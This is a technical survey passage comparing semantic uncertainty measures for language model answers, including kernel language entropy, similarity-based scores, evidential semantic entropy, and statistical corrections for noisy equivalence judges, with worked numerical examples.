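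### Kernel language entropy

A method can measure how similar each pair of answers is and compute an uncertainty score from those similarities, instead of dividing the answers into groups by meaning. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) does this with the same DeBERTa judge that ordinary semantic entropy uses.

1. For each pair of answers, the judge gives an NLI label in both directions. Entailment counts 1, neutral 0.5 and contradiction 0. The sum of the two values is the weight $W_{ij}$, which runs from 0 to 2.
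2. The weights define a graph whose nodes are the answers. Its Laplacian is $L=D-W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each answer's total weight.
3. The heat kernel $K=e^{-tL}$ turns the graph into a table of similarities. One can picture a unit of heat placed on each answer and left to flow along the links for a time $t$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is then the amount that has flowed from answer $j$ to answer $i$.
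4. Each entry is divided by $n\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}$, where $n$ is the number of answers. The diagonal entries then all equal $1/n$ and add up to 1.
5. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result are nonnegative and also add up to 1, so they behave like probabilities. Their entropy, known as the von Neumann entropy, is the score:

$$\mathrm{KLE}=-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i$$

Take three answers to the BSkyB question: "1 October 1998", "1998" and "1999". The full date entails the year and the reverse direction is neutral, so their weight is 1.5. "1999" contradicts both and has weight 0. With $t=0.3$, which is the default, the normalised kernel is

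$$\frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&0.42&0\\0.42&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0.474, 0.193 and 0.333, which give a kernel score of 1.037 nats. Ordinary semantic entropy would be 1.099 if the judge kept all three answers apart and 0.637 if it merged the first two. The kernel score lies between these values, much closer to the one for three separate answers.

#### Semantic entropy as a special case

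Nikitin and colleagues prove that for any clustering there is a kernel whose von Neumann entropy equals the semantic entropy. The kernel has one block per cluster. If a cluster has probability $p$ and contains $m$ answers, every entry in its block is $p/m$, and entries outside the blocks are 0. Each block has one eigenvalue equal to $p$, and the rest are 0. The kernel's nonzero eigenvalues are therefore the cluster probabilities, and their entropy is the semantic entropy.

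For the three BSkyB answers, merging the first two gives

$$\frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 2/3, 0 and 1/3, and the entropy is 0.637.

The theorem shows that kernels can express everything a partition can. It doesn't show how to choose between kernels, because the kernel it uses is built from a partition already chosen. As $t$ grows, heat spreads evenly through each connected part of the graph and the heat kernel approaches the same form. The score then approaches the discrete semantic entropy with each connected part as one cluster. When $t$ is close to 0, almost no heat flows and every answer counts as different. Raising $t$ therefore moves the score from a very fine division to a very coarse one.

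#### Results

Nikitin and colleagues tested twelve models on five datasets, with ten full-sentence answers per question. The heat kernel beat semantic entropy in most of the 60 combinations of model and dataset. Its average AUROC was 0.79 for Llama 2 70B Chat, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy, and 0.79 for Falcon 40B Instruct, compared with 0.75. Much of the gain came from the arithmetic problems in SVAMP, where AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.76 for Llama and from 0.66 to 0.77 for Falcon. The advantage was marginal for models without instruction tuning.

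The gain also seems to depend on answer length. When Nguyen and colleagues prompted six models for brief answers, the same heat kernel did no better than discrete semantic entropy with any of them. With Phi-3-mini, the kernel's AUROC was 0.77, against 0.80 for discrete semantic entropy. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues also asked for brief answers, and with Llama-2-7b they found that the kernel and semantic entropy differed by less than one point on all four datasets. These results would fit the explanation that degrees of similarity help mainly when answers partly agree, since short answers have less scope for partial agreement.

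### Comparing every pair directly

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the graph and the heat kernel are hard to interpret and may lose information. Their score uses the similarities directly. With $f(a_i,a_j)$ for the similarity of two answers and $\tau$ for a scale set by the user, it is

$$\mathrm{SNNE}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{f(a_i,a_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

The inner sum is large if answer $i$ resembles many of the others. The score is the negative average of the logarithms of these sums, so it rises as the answers become less alike. Because the exponential gives close matches extra weight, one odd answer has less influence than it would in a plain average.

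The formula works with any similarity function. In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues use ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. "1 October 1998" and "1998" share one word, which is all of the shorter answer and a third of the longer one, so their similarity is 0.5. "1999" shares no words with either. With $\tau=1$, the three answers score −1.637. Three answers with no words in common would score −1.551, and three identical ones −2.099. These scores can be used to rank questions, but they are not entropies in nats.

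Discrete semantic entropy is a special case here too. If $f=\tau\ln(1/n)$ for answers in the same cluster and $f=-\infty$ for all others, the inner sum equals the cluster's share of the answers. A second version of the formula weights answers by their probabilities and recovers full semantic entropy in a similar way. As with kernels, the proof starts from a clustering. The similarity used in practice never goes below 0, so with $\tau=1$ an answer with no words in common still counts for 37% as much as an identical one.

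The method's average AUROC over five question-answering datasets was 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 0.79 and 0.80 for discrete semantic entropy. For the four other models, the gain was 0.01 or 0.02.

The difference was greater for summaries, where answers are longer. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the average quality of the summaries improves when one discards the most uncertain ones, on a scale where 1 is the best possible ordering by uncertainty. They measured quality with BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare each summary with a reference summary. The figure for Phi-3-mini rose from 0.37 to 0.64. For translations it rose from 0.70 to 0.75. They did not test answers of several sentences.

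The question-answering results have a weakness because the correctness grader also used word overlap, accepting an answer if its F1 overlap with the reference passed 50%. As with *SINdex*, the judge and the grader could therefore make the same mistake about a correct answer in unusual words. This is less likely for the summaries graded by BERTScore, which does not simply count shared words.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute part of their gain to differences between answers within a cluster, which semantic entropy ignores. However, in a case study in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) found that the entropy of the wording once the meaning is fixed correlated only weakly with whether the answer was right. If that holds more widely, similarity between clusters should matter more than differences within them.

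### Vague answers and precise ones

A similarity of 0.5 doesn't show which of two answers is more precise. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues preserve this distinction in evidential semantic entropy. Their judge merges answers that entail each other, as usual, but also records when one cluster entails another but not vice versa. The precise answer then corresponds to a subset of the possibilities the vague one allows.

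Their example is the question of whose coronation William Walton's march was written for. They use evidence theory, an extension of probability theory, to assign probability to a set of possibilities without specifying how it is divided among those possibilities.

| Answer | Possibilities it allows | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "george vi" or "george VI" | George VI | 0.5 |
| "queen elizabeth ii" | Elizabeth II | 0.1 |
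| "queen elizabeth" | Elizabeth II or another Queen Elizabeth | 0.1 |
| "edward viii" | Edward VIII | 0.1 |
| Not sampled | Any of these or someone else | 0.2 |

To compute an entropy, the method divides each probability equally among the possibilities in its set. Elizabeth II receives 0.1 from the precise answer, half of the 0.1 from the vague one and a fifth of the 0.2 from unsampled answers, for a total of 0.19. The full distribution is 0.54 for George VI, 0.19 for Elizabeth II, 0.09 for another Queen Elizabeth, 0.14 for Edward VIII and 0.04 for anyone else. Its entropy is 1.27 nats. If each sampled answer were half as probable, this entropy would rise to 1.52 nats, while ordinary semantic entropy would stay at 1.07.

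Most of this difference comes from the unsampled answers. If we leave them out and rescale the rest, recognising that "queen elizabeth" is vague lowers the entropy only from 1.07 to 1.04. Merging "queen elizabeth" with "queen elizabeth ii" would lower the entropy to 0.90. The first reduction is small because the method gives half of the vague answer's probability to some other Queen Elizabeth, however unlikely that reading is.

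The possibilities also have to exclude one another, and here they arguably don't. Walton's march accompanied the 1937 coronation of George VI, at which his wife, also called Queen Elizabeth, was crowned too. "Queen Elizabeth" is therefore compatible with "George VI", but the method does not account for this because it builds its list of possibilities from the judge's entailment labels.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues compared their method with seven others, using ten models, four datasets and five short answers per question. It won significantly more often than it lost against each of them. But the gains in AUROC were small. In the detailed results for Llama-2-7b and Falcon-40b-instruct, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.3 points below that of semantic entropy to 2.6 points above.

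These results don't show that the treatment of vague answers is responsible. The probability of unsampled answers, used alone as a score, did better than the full method for Llama-2-7b on Google searches (78.2 against 77.5) and arithmetic problems (89.2 against 88.6), but worse on the other two datasets. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested different entropy formulas, but not a version without the links between vague and precise answers.

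One example shows how unsampled answers can raise the evidential score. Asked who created the fictional Sergeant Cuff, Falcon-40b-instruct wrongly answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins. All its samples fell in one cluster, so semantic entropy was 0. The evidential score was about 0.33 nats, solely because the sampled strings accounted for only 80% of the probability.

The method needs token probabilities, so it cannot be used with models that don't provide them. It is also limited to short answers. Any particular long string has a low probability, so nearly all the probability would count as unsampled.

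### What each method assumes about sameness

Liang and colleagues survey methods for measuring a model's uncertainty and group them by where in the computation the measurement is made. A method can use the updates that individual components make, hidden states, token probabilities or meanings. Methods that use meanings need a relation $R$ that takes two outputs and returns how much they agree. Of the four kinds, only this one is defined using something outside the model.

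The values of $R$ may be yes-or-no verdicts or degrees, and Liang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of resulting meaning space: clusters, graphs, manifolds and reports. In a cluster space, two answers either share a meaning or don't. A graph has a value for each pair of answers. The name "manifold" suggests a continuous space, such as the space of embeddings. A report is the model's own output about its uncertainty, and the relation is internal to the model.

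The methods in this section use clusters or graphs, but they assume different things about the relation.

| Method | What the relation must provide | Main settings besides the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Yes-or-no verdicts that form a partition | Rule for turning labels into matches |
| Evidential semantic entropy | One-way entailments without cycles between clusters | Equal division of a vague answer's probability |
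| Kernel language entropy | A symmetric weight for each pair | Value of each NLI label, type of kernel, $t$ |
| Nguyen and colleagues' score | A number for each pair | Similarity function, $\tau$ |

Evidential semantic entropy also has to handle conflicting verdicts, because a cycle of entailments would make a set a strict subset of itself. So it merges clusters until no cycles remain. Such conflicts seem to be rare with short answers. On TriviaQA, ordinary greedy clusters contained an average of only 0.006 to 0.012 pairs per question that failed the mutual entailment test. The new procedure lowered this to between 0.002 and 0.004.

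Kernel language entropy and Nguyen and colleagues' score do not require similarity to be transitive. "1998" can be similar to two dates that are not similar to each other, and neither method has to override any of those judgments. But Liang and colleagues' warning that the observation "is only as faithful as the implementation of R" applies to degrees of similarity as much as to clusters.

### Do degrees remove the choice or move it?

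Using degrees of similarity removes the dependence on the order of the answers. Kernel language entropy and Nguyen and colleagues' score both use every pair of answers, so shuffling the answers doesn't change the result. The exception is a variant of kernel language entropy that first clusters the answers with the greedy algorithm and then compares the clusters.

Degrees of similarity also make a single verdict matter less. In the example with "1 October 1998", "1998" and "1999", suppose the judge changes its verdict on whether "1998" entails the full date from neutral to entailment. Semantic entropy drops by 0.462, from 1.099 to 0.637, while the kernel score drops by 0.040, from 1.037 to 0.997. Part of this stability comes from the kernel score's narrower range. With the default settings, three answers that all entail one another score 0.733, and ten such answers score 0.153. Full agreement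 therefore no longer gives a score of 0, and scores from different numbers of samples are even harder to compare than before.

However, choosing $t$ and the value given to neutral pairs still involves deciding how finely to divide meaning. The table gives the scores for two questions with ten answers each, using the unnormalised Laplacian described above. For the first question, the judge labels every pair neutral in both directions. For the second, the answers form two groups of five, and each answer agrees with the others in its group and contradicts those in the other group.

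| Method | Ten neutral answers | Five against five |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 2.303 | 0.693 |
| Kernel language entropy, $t=0.1$ | 2.229 | 2.193 |
| Kernel language entropy, $t=0.3$ | 1.299 | 1.373 |
| Kernel language entropy, $t=1$ | 0.004 | 0.695 |

Semantic entropy makes the first question look far more uncertain. With the default $t$ of 0.3, the order reverses, and with $t=1$, the ten neutral answers look almost unanimous.

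Either order can be right. If the ten neutral answers are different true details about a person's life, a low score is appropriate. But Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a model's answers variously linked the function of the protein STARD10 to the mTOR pathway, cell migration, meiotic recombination and lipid metabolism. A protein can have several functions, so a judge could reasonably label these answers neutral, even though the model was confabulating. Semantic entropy correctly flagged the confabulation, but a kernel with a large $t$ might not.

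Nikitin and colleagues offer a way to choose $t$ without labelled answers. They plot the entropy as they add links one by one to a graph that starts with none, and reject values of $t$ for which the entropy collapses almost at once. In their tests, the default settings did about as well as settings tuned on 100 labelled examples per dataset. This makes the method practical, but the plots only rule out extreme values and don't show which differences matter to the user.

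The scale $\tau$ hardly affects how well Nguyen and colleagues' score performs. As $\tau$ went from 0.1 to 100, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 0.830 and 0.832. The choice of similarity function matters more. On the summaries graded by BERTScore, word overlap scored 0.64, an NLI model 0.57 and embeddings 0.56.

Word overlap does well there, but it can rank pairs of short factual answers in the wrong order. "1 October 1998" and "3 October 1998" contradict each other, but they share two words out of three, so their similarity is 0.67. "1 October 1998" and "1998" are compatible, but their similarity is only 0.5. No value of $\tau$ can correct this, because $\tau$ rescales all similarities without changing their order.

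More elaborate methods add more settings. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, let each answer belong partly to several groups. They multiply an embedding similarity by an NLI score, each raised to a power that sets its influence. They also choose the number of groups, how sharply answers divide among them, and the order of the Rényi entropy. Rényi entropy generalises Shannon entropy, and its order sets how much weight common meanings get relative to rare ones.

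Li and Du avoid the greedy algorithm's dependence on order, but their formula for group membership depends on an arbitrary choice of sign. It applies a softmax, which turns numbers into shares, to the coordinates of eigenvectors. Reversing all the signs of an eigenvector leaves it valid but changes the shares. Two correct computations on the same answers could therefore give different scores unless the software sets the signs by a fixed rule.

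None of these settings accounts for who is asking. The historian and the lawyer get the same similarity between "1998" and "1 October 1998", although the difference matters only to the lawyer. For the three answers "1 October 1998", "1998" and "1999", the historian needs the division by year, which gives a score of 0.637. Kernel language entropy gives 1.037, and evidential semantic entropy, with equal probabilities and no unsampled answers, gives 1.011. Either method would give the historian's score only if the judge treated the year and the full date as equivalent, which is the same decision that a partition requires.

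## Can the judge's errors be corrected statistically?

Once we have settled how finely to distinguish meanings, so that every answer belongs to exactly one, we can estimate the score a perfect judge would have given, provided the judge's mistakes are random and we know how often they happen. Epidemiologists do the same when they correct an infection rate for a test's known rate of false positives.

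In the usual model, each of $n$ answers has a hidden meaning, drawn independently with probabilities $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$. The judge compares every pair of answers and declares them equivalent with probability $q+\Delta$ if their meanings match and $q$ if they don't, independently for each pair. The rate of false merges is $q$, and the rate of false splits is $1-q-\Delta$. $\Delta$ measures how well the judge tells the two cases apart, and is 1 for a perfect judge (which has $q=0$) and 0 for a judge that is guessing.

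### Correcting the share of matches

Two answers have the same meaning with probability $P_2=\sum_c\theta_c^2$. The expected share of "equivalent" verdicts is therefore $q+\Delta P_2$, and we can solve for $P_2$:

$$P_2=\frac{\text{share of "equivalent" verdicts}-q}{\Delta}$$

If a model's answers all have the same meaning, a judge with $q=0.1$ and $\Delta=0.8$ will on average call 90% of the pairs equivalent. If we treated these verdicts as error-free and assumed two meanings, the squares of their probabilities would have to add up to 0.9. This gives probabilities of 0.947 and 0.053, and an entropy of 0.21 nats. The corrected sum is $(0.9-0.1)/0.8=1$, so there is only one meaning and the entropy is 0.

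The same judge can also make answers look less uncertain than they are. With four equally likely meanings, $P_2$ is 0.25 but the expected share is 0.3. With two equally likely meanings, both are 0.5 because the false merges and false splits cancel. The judge's errors therefore bring high and low scores closer together.

This correction matters when the size of the score matters, but it does very little for ranking questions. It is linear with a positive slope, so if $q$ and $\Delta$ are the same for every question, it can't reverse the order of two shares. With at most two meanings, the entropy depends only on $P_2$, so AUROC would not improve either.

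The correction also works only on average. Ten answers give 45 verdicts, and if all ten mean the same, the share of "equivalent" verdicts has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. If the judge accepts 38 pairs, the corrected $P_2$ is 0.93 and the entropy is 0.155 nats instead of 0. If it accepts 43, the corrected $P_2$ is 1.07, which is impossible, so we have to cut it back to 1. Dividing by $\Delta$ magnifies this noise. For a judge with $\Delta=0.1$ that accepts about half of all pairs, the standard deviation of the corrected $P_2$ is about 0.75, although $P_2$ can only lie between 0 and 1.

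With three or more meanings, $P_2$ doesn't determine the entropy. Probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 give $P_2=0.5$, and so do 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but the entropies are 0.693 and 0.868 nats. To tell these two distributions apart, we also need $P_3=\sum_c\theta_c^3$, the probability that three answers all share a meaning. $P_3$ is 0.25 in the first case and 0.31 in the second.

### How weak can a judge be?

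Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments*, a preprint from October 2026, extend the correction to any fixed number of meanings. They assume that $q$, $\Delta$ and an upper limit $K$ on the number of meanings are known. Their estimator never sorts the answers into clusters:

1. Replace each verdict, coded as 1 or 0, by (verdict − $q$)/$\Delta$. The result averages 1 for a matching pair and 0 for any other pair.
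2. To estimate $P_3$, take three answers and multiply the rescaled verdicts on two of the pairs. The product averages 1 if all three answers match and 0 otherwise. In general, $k$ answers need $k-1$ verdicts that connect them without forming a loop, a pattern called a tree. Average over all such trees to get $P_k$, for every $k$ up to $K$.
3. Move the estimates to the nearest values that real probabilities could produce.
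4. Solve for the probabilities and compute their entropy.

The noise comes mainly from the last of these numbers, $P_K$. There are about $n^K$ groups of $K$ answers, and each product contains $K-1$ factors that have been divided by $\Delta$. The variance of the average is therefore of order $1/N$, where

$$N=n^K\Delta^{2K-2}$$

Yu and Liu study weak judges, for which $n\Delta^2$ is small and one usually can't tell which answers share a meaning. If there are at most three meanings and $\Delta$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, even the best guess at a single answer's meaning is eventually no better than always naming the most common meaning. One can still recover the entropy if $N$ grows without limit, but if $N$ stays bounded as $n$ grows, no method's worst-case error shrinks to zero.

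For a fixed $\Delta$ above zero, more answers always increase $N$, so any judge that does better than guessing is good enough if there are enough answers. The threshold gives the number of answers a weak judge needs. With five meanings, halving $\Delta$ requires about three times as many answers to keep $N$ the same.

How fast the error falls depends on how many meanings can be rare, because rare meanings contribute a lot to the entropy and almost nothing to $P_2$, the chance that two answers match. For example, if a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, $P_2$ is 0.820 and the entropy is 0.325 nats. If the model replaces the second answer with ten different ones at 0.01 each, $P_2$ falls only to 0.811, while the entropy rises to 0.555 nats.

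Yu and Liu call a meaning rare if its probability is below a fixed cut-off. The smallest achievable worst-case squared error is of order $1/N$ if no meaning can be rare, $(\ln N)^2/N$ if one can, and $N^{-1/s}$ if $s$ of them can, for $s$ of two or more. With five possible meanings and a judge that remains weak, halving the typical error takes about 1.3 times as many answers if no meaning can be rare, and three times as many if four can. One estimator achieves all these rates and does not need the number of rare meanings as an input.

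These results apply to large samples and leave out constant factors, so they don't give the size of the error for the usual ten answers. Yu and Liu's numerical checks test the steps of their proofs on simulated verdicts, not on answers from a language model.

### Errors that depend on which meanings are compared

A single false-merge rate is hard to believe. A judge is more likely to confuse KRAS G12C with KRAS G12D than with a lipid.

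Correcting with average error rates can make an individual score worse. Suppose a model gives those two mutations equally often, so the entropy should be 0.693 nats. The judge accepts 90% of matching pairs, as before. Its false-merge rate averages 10% over many questions but is 50% for these two near-identical names. The expected share of "equivalent" verdicts is then 0.7. If we take that share at face value and assume two meanings, we get an entropy of 0.477 nats. Correcting it with $q=0.1$ and $\Delta=0.8$ gives 0.417 nats, which is further from the true value.

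*Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, another October 2026 preprint, analyzes the case of three meanings where the judge has a different, known error rate for each pair. The two preprints share an author, so they are not independent checks on each other.

The table gives the best achievable squared error for three kinds of weak judge. The last column gives the number of answers at which the relevant version of $N$ reaches 1 when $\Delta=0.1$. This number is a rough guide to when the estimates start to be informative, not a recommended sample size.

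| Judge, with three meanings | Order of the squared error | Answers at $\Delta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same two rates for all pairs | $(n^3\Delta^4)^{-1/2}$ | 22 |
| Rate of true matches varies by meaning | $(n^5\Delta^8)^{-1/5}$ | 40 |
| All rates vary, favourable cases | $(n^4\Delta^6)^{-1/3}$ | 32 |
| All rates vary, unfavourable cases | $(n^4\Delta^6)^{-1/3}$, once $n^5\Delta^8$ is large enough | 40 |

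The hardest case is a model with one common meaning and several rare ones if the rates are constant, but it can be one in which every meaning is common if all the rates vary. Usually, at some set of probabilities, answers of every meaning receive "equivalent" verdicts equally often. Close to that point, averages over groups of two or three answers can't distinguish a small shift in the probabilities from the equal and opposite shift. The two shifts lead to different entropies, and telling them apart requires groups of four answers.

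If the judge has constant rates, that point is where all the meanings are equally likely. Entropy is at its maximum there and hardly changes with a small shift, so confusing a shift with its mirror image does little harm.

A second problem in the unfavourable cases is that two quite different sets of probabilities can give the same expected values for all the tree averages on up to four answers. The preprint finds two such sets, with entropies of 0.654 and 0.483 nats, for a judge that accepts matching pairs 60%, 58.5% and 57.5% of the time, depending on the meaning, and non-matching pairs 47%, 50.5% and 52% of the time. Telling them apart requires groups of five answers. If $n^5\Delta^8$ stays bounded, no method can do so reliably, however well we know the error rates. In a random sample of judges from the class under study, about three quarters had such a pair.

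### Clustering the noisy verdicts

The other approach is to reconstruct the clusters and compute the entropy from their sizes. The spectral clustering method described earlier does this. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, analyses it under the model with constant error rates. (The paper also goes by a title with "uncertainty" in place of "variability", and this Liu is not Yu's co-author.)

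The method doesn't require $q$ or $\Delta$, because it searches for groups of answers with more links within them than between them. It does require the number of clusters, $K$, but Liu suggests estimating $K$ by checking how well different values predict held-out verdicts. The theorem also assumes that no cluster is too small a fraction of the answers.

Under these assumptions, the estimate converges to the true entropy as the number of answers, $n$, grows. Liu splits the error into a part due to the judge, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and a part due to sampling, which shrinks more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. The judge's part shrinks faster because $n$ answers give $n(n-1)/2$ verdicts but only $n$ draws from the generating model. Going from 10 answers to 100 multiplies the draws by 10 and the verdicts by 110.

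The guarantee is very loose at realistic sample sizes. For three meanings with the rarest at 20%, the sampling part of the bound is about 4.1 nats with 70 answers, although the entropy of three meanings can't exceed 1.1 nats. Reducing that part to 0.1 nats would take around 280,000 answers. The theorem shows that the method works given enough answers, but its performance in practice has to be judged from the tests.

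Liu tested the correction on sentences that list a man's hobbies. Two sentences mean the same if they name the same hobbies in any order, so the correct clusters are known. Six language models served as judges. The table gives their acceptance rates and the average error in nats, over ten runs, for a set of three clusters that hold 20%, 30% and 50% of the sentences. The true entropy of this set is 1.03 nats.

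| Judge | Accepts matching pairs | Accepts other pairs | Error, 30 sentences | Error, 70 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Command R | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Ministral-3B | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The first four judges do well even though Phi-3.5 misses 33% of the true matches and Command R misses 39%. The errors jump when $\Delta$ falls below about 0.4. Liu says the theory doesn't predict this jump.

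Llama's result shows that it is easier to estimate how many pairs match than to work out which sentences belong together. With 30 sentences, the smallest cluster has six. Each of those has five true matches, and Llama misses all five 39% of the time, which leaves the algorithm with no links to use in placing the sentence. Of the 435 pairs, 156 really match, and Llama accepts about 27. Dividing the accepted share by 0.17, the fraction of true matches Llama accepts, recovers the true share of 36%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

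These tests favor the method. The sentences are artificial, the sample is several times the usual ten, the algorithm is given $K$, and every cluster is fairly large. Liu also measured the error against the entropy of the actual sentences, so the figures exclude sampling error.

### Meanings that no sample contains

Sampling error would remain even if we corrected every verdict. A meaning with probability 5% is missing from ten answers 60% of the time. Even when no meaning is missing, small samples tend to be more lopsided than the distribution they come from. If two meanings are equally likely, the true entropy is 0.693 nats, but the discrete semantic entropy of ten answers averages 0.640 even with a perfect judge.

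The share of matching pairs doesn't have this bias. Averaged over many samples, it equals $P_2$ for the generating model whatever the value of $n$. The problem returns when we convert $P_2$ and related quantities into an entropy, because rare meanings hardly affect these quantities. Yu and Liu address this by assuming a limit, $K$, on the number of meanings. If a model can produce 50 different answers and we set $K$ to 5, we can't recover the rest even if we know $q$ and $\Delta$ exactly.

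Correcting only one of the two errors can make the score less accurate. As McCabe and colleagues noted, false splits raise the score while a small sample lowers it, so removing only the false splits may leave the score further below the true value than it was above it before.

### Are the errors really random?

The correction assumes that the judge's errors are independent across verdicts. But many judges are deterministic, and sampled answers repeat, so the same error can recur. Suppose a language model answers "Vienna" five times and "Vienna, Austria" five times, and the judge wrongly decides that these differ. That one mistake makes 25 of the 45 verdicts wrong. The share of "equivalent" verdicts is 0.44, which the correction with $q=0.1$ and $\Delta=0.8$ changes to 0.43. The nearest value possible with two meanings is 0.5, so the corrected entropy is 0.693 nats, even though the language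 model is certain of its answer.

Sampling more answers doesn't help here. With 100 answers split the same way, 2,500 of the 4,950 verdicts are wrong, all because of the same mistake. The theorems rely on the number of verdicts growing much faster than the number of answers, but this helps only if the verdicts are independent. Asking a language model the same question repeatedly at a nonzero temperature would average out its random errors, but not a misreading that it makes every time. Yu and Liu list dependent verdicts as an open problem.

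The model also assumes that a true partition exists, so it treats any conflict between verdicts as noise. But a judge that merges compatible answers will merge "Austria" with both "Vienna" and "Salzburg" every time, while keeping those two apart. We could give "Austria" a meaning of its own and let the error rates vary by pair, but the entropy would then count a vague answer as an alternative to the precise ones. Liu acknowledges a related limit, that the method cannot represent texts that agree on some points and disagree on others.

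### Whose labels set the error rates?

To find $q$ and $\Delta$, somebody has to label pairs of answers as matching or not. The correction needs both numbers, so overall accuracy is not enough. The two imaginary judges described earlier each made 22 errors on 300 pairs, of which 240 matched, so both are 92.7% accurate. If all the errors were missed matches, then $q=0$ and $\Delta=0.91$. If they were all false merges, then $q=0.37$ and $\Delta=0.63$. When 90% of the verdicts on a question are "equivalent" and there are again two meanings, the corrected entropy is 0.03 nats with the first pair of values and 0.29 nats with the second.

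The labelled pairs should also resemble the pairs the judge will see. Wrong answers to easy trivia name quite different things, so rates measured on trivia will understate how often the judge falsely merges answers to questions about similar mutations.

Labels also depend on what the labeller counts as the same answer. Suppose a judge applies mutual entailment without a mistake, and two people label 100 pairs of dates to calibrate it. Half the pairs give the same date in different words, and the other half pair a full date with its year alone. The judge merges only the first half, because a year doesn't entail a full date. A lawyer who needs the day labels only those pairs as matches, so the judge has made no errors by the lawyer's labels. A historian who needs only the year labels all 100 pairs as matches, so by those labels the judge has missed 50. Both agree that different years don't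 match, and the judge never merges those, so $q=0$ for both. But $\Delta$ is 1 for the lawyer and 0.5 for the historian.

Now a model answers "1998" and "1 October 1998" equally often, and half the judge's verdicts are "equivalent". Correcting with the lawyer's labels leaves $P_2$ at 0.5 and the entropy at 0.693 nats. Correcting with the historian's labels doubles $P_2$ to 1 and reduces the entropy to 0. Each result is right by the standard of the person who supplied the labels.

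The historian's correction fails on the next question, though. If the model answers "1998" and "2001" equally often, half the verdicts are again "equivalent", and the correction again returns 0, although the years differ. The correction relies on the judge missing matches at random, but the judge rejects every pair of a year and a full date and accepts every rewording. On the BSkyB question, those verdicts form two groups with no conflicts, so spectral clustering with two clusters would return the lawyer's partition. More answers would only make that result more certain, so the historian needs a judge that compares years.

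## Can the generating model supply its own equivalence relation?

A language model's sampled answers come with no labels for meaning, but the model itself might provide a way to group them without an outside judge. One could prompt it to compare two answers, use the hidden states it computes as it writes, or check its probabilities against how often it is right.

### Asking the model about its own answers

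Farquhar and colleagues list LLaMA 2 among the language models that could judge entailment. LLaMA 2 Chat also wrote some of the answers in their study, so it could have grouped its own answers. They chose GPT-3.5 instead, which wrote none of them.

McCabe and colleagues' POTATO experiment comes close to a direct comparison, because GPT-4o-mini grouped its own answers. By one of the three measures, its groups were closer to the human sorter's than DeBERTaV3's were. But DeBERTaV3 is a different kind of model and did not see the question, so self-judging may not explain the difference. A fairer test would give the same answers and the same prompt to a second language model of similar ability.

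*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* uses the generating model to judge its own answers. It trains five LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on one frozen language model, producing five slightly different versions of the model. Together, the versions generate the candidate answers. Each version then judges whether two candidates give the same answer to the question, and accepts the pair if "yes" is at least as probable as "no". A candidate joins a cluster only if all five versions accept its pairing with the cluster's most probable member.

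The method also computes a looser partition from the same model's verdicts. It links two candidates if at least one version accepts the match, and puts all connected candidates in the same cluster. Each strict cluster lies inside a loose one, so by the chain rule the loose partition never has the higher entropy. Suppose all five versions match "Vienna" with "Vienna, Austria", and one of them also matches "Austria" with "Vienna". For the ten answers in the earlier example, the strict partition has an entropy of 0.802 nats and the loose one 0.325.

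The credal method detects errors well, but this is only weak evidence that self-judging works. With Gemma-2-9B on CoQA, its AUROC was 0.844, against 0.709 for semantic entropy with an NLI model as the judge. The entropy of the five versions' averaged next-token probabilities, computed without grouping anything by meaning, still gave 0.806.

Whoever writes the prompt also helps choose which relation the model supplies. In the credal method, the model judges whether two candidates give the same answer, while under Farquhar and colleagues' prompt it judges whether one answer entails the other. A model could reasonably match "1998" with "1 October 1998" under the first prompt but not under the second.

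### Do a model's verdicts match its answers?

If a model's verdicts don't fit the way it generates answers, using it as its own judge has little advantage over using another model. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, tested this fit for verdicts about correctness. In their trivia test, a model wrote one correct and one misleading answer to a question, then had to pick the correct one when shown both in random order. They avoided asking whether a single answer was correct, because a model that always answered yes would then look perfectly consistent.

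GPT-4 picked its own answer as the correct one 95.3% of the time, and the open model Alpaca-30B did so 79.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The averages across all the tasks, which included arithmetic and rewriting text in a given style, were only 75.8% for GPT-4 and 59.9% for Alpaca-30B.

These models are from 2023. A model that is consistent about which answer is right may also still be inconsistent about which answers mean the same. The trivia test may be easier than clustering, since the model had deliberately made one answer wrong. *RankAlign* (2025) argues that generation and verdicts should agree across the whole set of candidate answers, not just those the model generates. Semantic entropy has a similar requirement, because a mistaken verdict about an improbable sample can also change the score.

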